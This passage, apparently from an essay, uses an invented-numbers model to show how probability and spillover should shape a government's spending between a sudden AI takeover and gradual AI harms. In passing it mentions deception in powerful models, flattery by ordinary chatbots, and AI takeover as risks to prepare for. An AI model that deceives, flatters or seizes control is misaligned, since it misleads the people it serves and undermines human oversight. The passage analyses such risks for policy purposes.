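A simple example with invented numbers shows how probability and spillover affect the choice. Suppose a government has a budget of 100 to spend on two possible catastrophes. The sudden one has a probability of 0.1 and the gradual one has a probability of 0.3. They are equally bad, and spending x on either prevents it with probability

1 − e^(−x/50)

The first 50 units prevent a catastrophe with a probability of about 63%, and the next 50 raise this only to 86%. Because of these diminishing returns, the government shouldn't simply spend everything on the likelier event. If it spends x on the sudden event, it should keep moving money until the last unit does equal good in both places:

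0.1 × e^(−x/50) = 0.3 × e^(−(100 − x)/50)

The solution is x = 50 − 25 ln 3, so the best split is about 22.5 for the sudden event and 77.5 for the gradual one. The gradual event is three times as likely and gets a little over three times as much money, but these ratios are close only because the budget is 100. With a budget of 200, the best split would be about 72.5 to 127.5. In general, the first 55 or so should go to the gradual event and anything beyond that should be divided equally, so the conflict becomes less severe as the budget grows.

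Now suppose that half of each unit spent on the sudden event also counts as preparation for the gradual one. For example, a method developed to detect deception in a powerful model might also catch some of the flattery in ordinary chatbots. The best split becomes about 53 to 47, although neither probability has changed.

| Share of takeoff spending that also counts against gradual harm | Best spending on the sudden event | Best spending on the gradual event |
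|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| One quarter | 34 | 66 |
| One half | 53 | 47 |
| Three quarters | 91.5 | 8.5 |

The split moves so far because, with spillover, the gradual event loses only half a unit of protection for each unit the government moves to the sudden event. At 53 to 47, the gradual event still gets the benefit of about 73.5 units, only four fewer than before, while direct spending on the sudden event has more than doubled. Without spillover, the government would choose this split only if it thought the sudden event had a probability of about 0.34 instead of 0.1. People who argue only about how likely a takeoff is therefore ignore spillover, which can matter just as much.

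Getting the split wrong does less harm than it might appear from the table. If half of the takeoff spending spills over, the remaining risks add up to 10.4% under the best split and 11.5% if the government keeps the old one. That difference would be serious for a real catastrophe, but both splits are far better than doing nothing, which leaves the total at 40%.

Spillover can also favour the critics. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can worsen other existential risks. If so, reducing those harms also offers some protection against a takeover. Suppose half of each unit spent on the gradual event also counts as spending on the sudden one, but spending on the sudden event does nothing about the gradual one. The government should then spend all 100 units on the gradual event.

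It should do the same if half of the spending on each event also protects against the other. Spending 100 on the gradual event already provides 50 units of protection against the sudden one, and with these numbers moving any of it would do slightly more harm than good. So defenders of takeoff work can't rely on spillover alone. They need their work to help more with gradual harm than work on gradual harm helps with takeoff, and this will vary by project. Training a model to be honest probably does much more to reduce gradual harm than sealing a test environment does.

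Real budgets involve more than two events, nobody knows the curves, and people disagree about the inputs for different reasons. *Why They Disagree* found that disputes about existential risk and about jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, which correspond to the probabilities and the spillover in this example. Better evidence could narrow those disagreements. Disputes about AI companions had more to do with values and definitions, such as whether relief from loneliness counts as a benefit when the partner is artificial.

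The assumption that the two catastrophes are equally bad also depends partly on values. Someone might think a takeover would be ten times as bad, perhaps because it could end humanity while a gradual loss of influence would leave people alive. That person would want to devote about 80 of the 100 units to the sudden event, even with no spillover.
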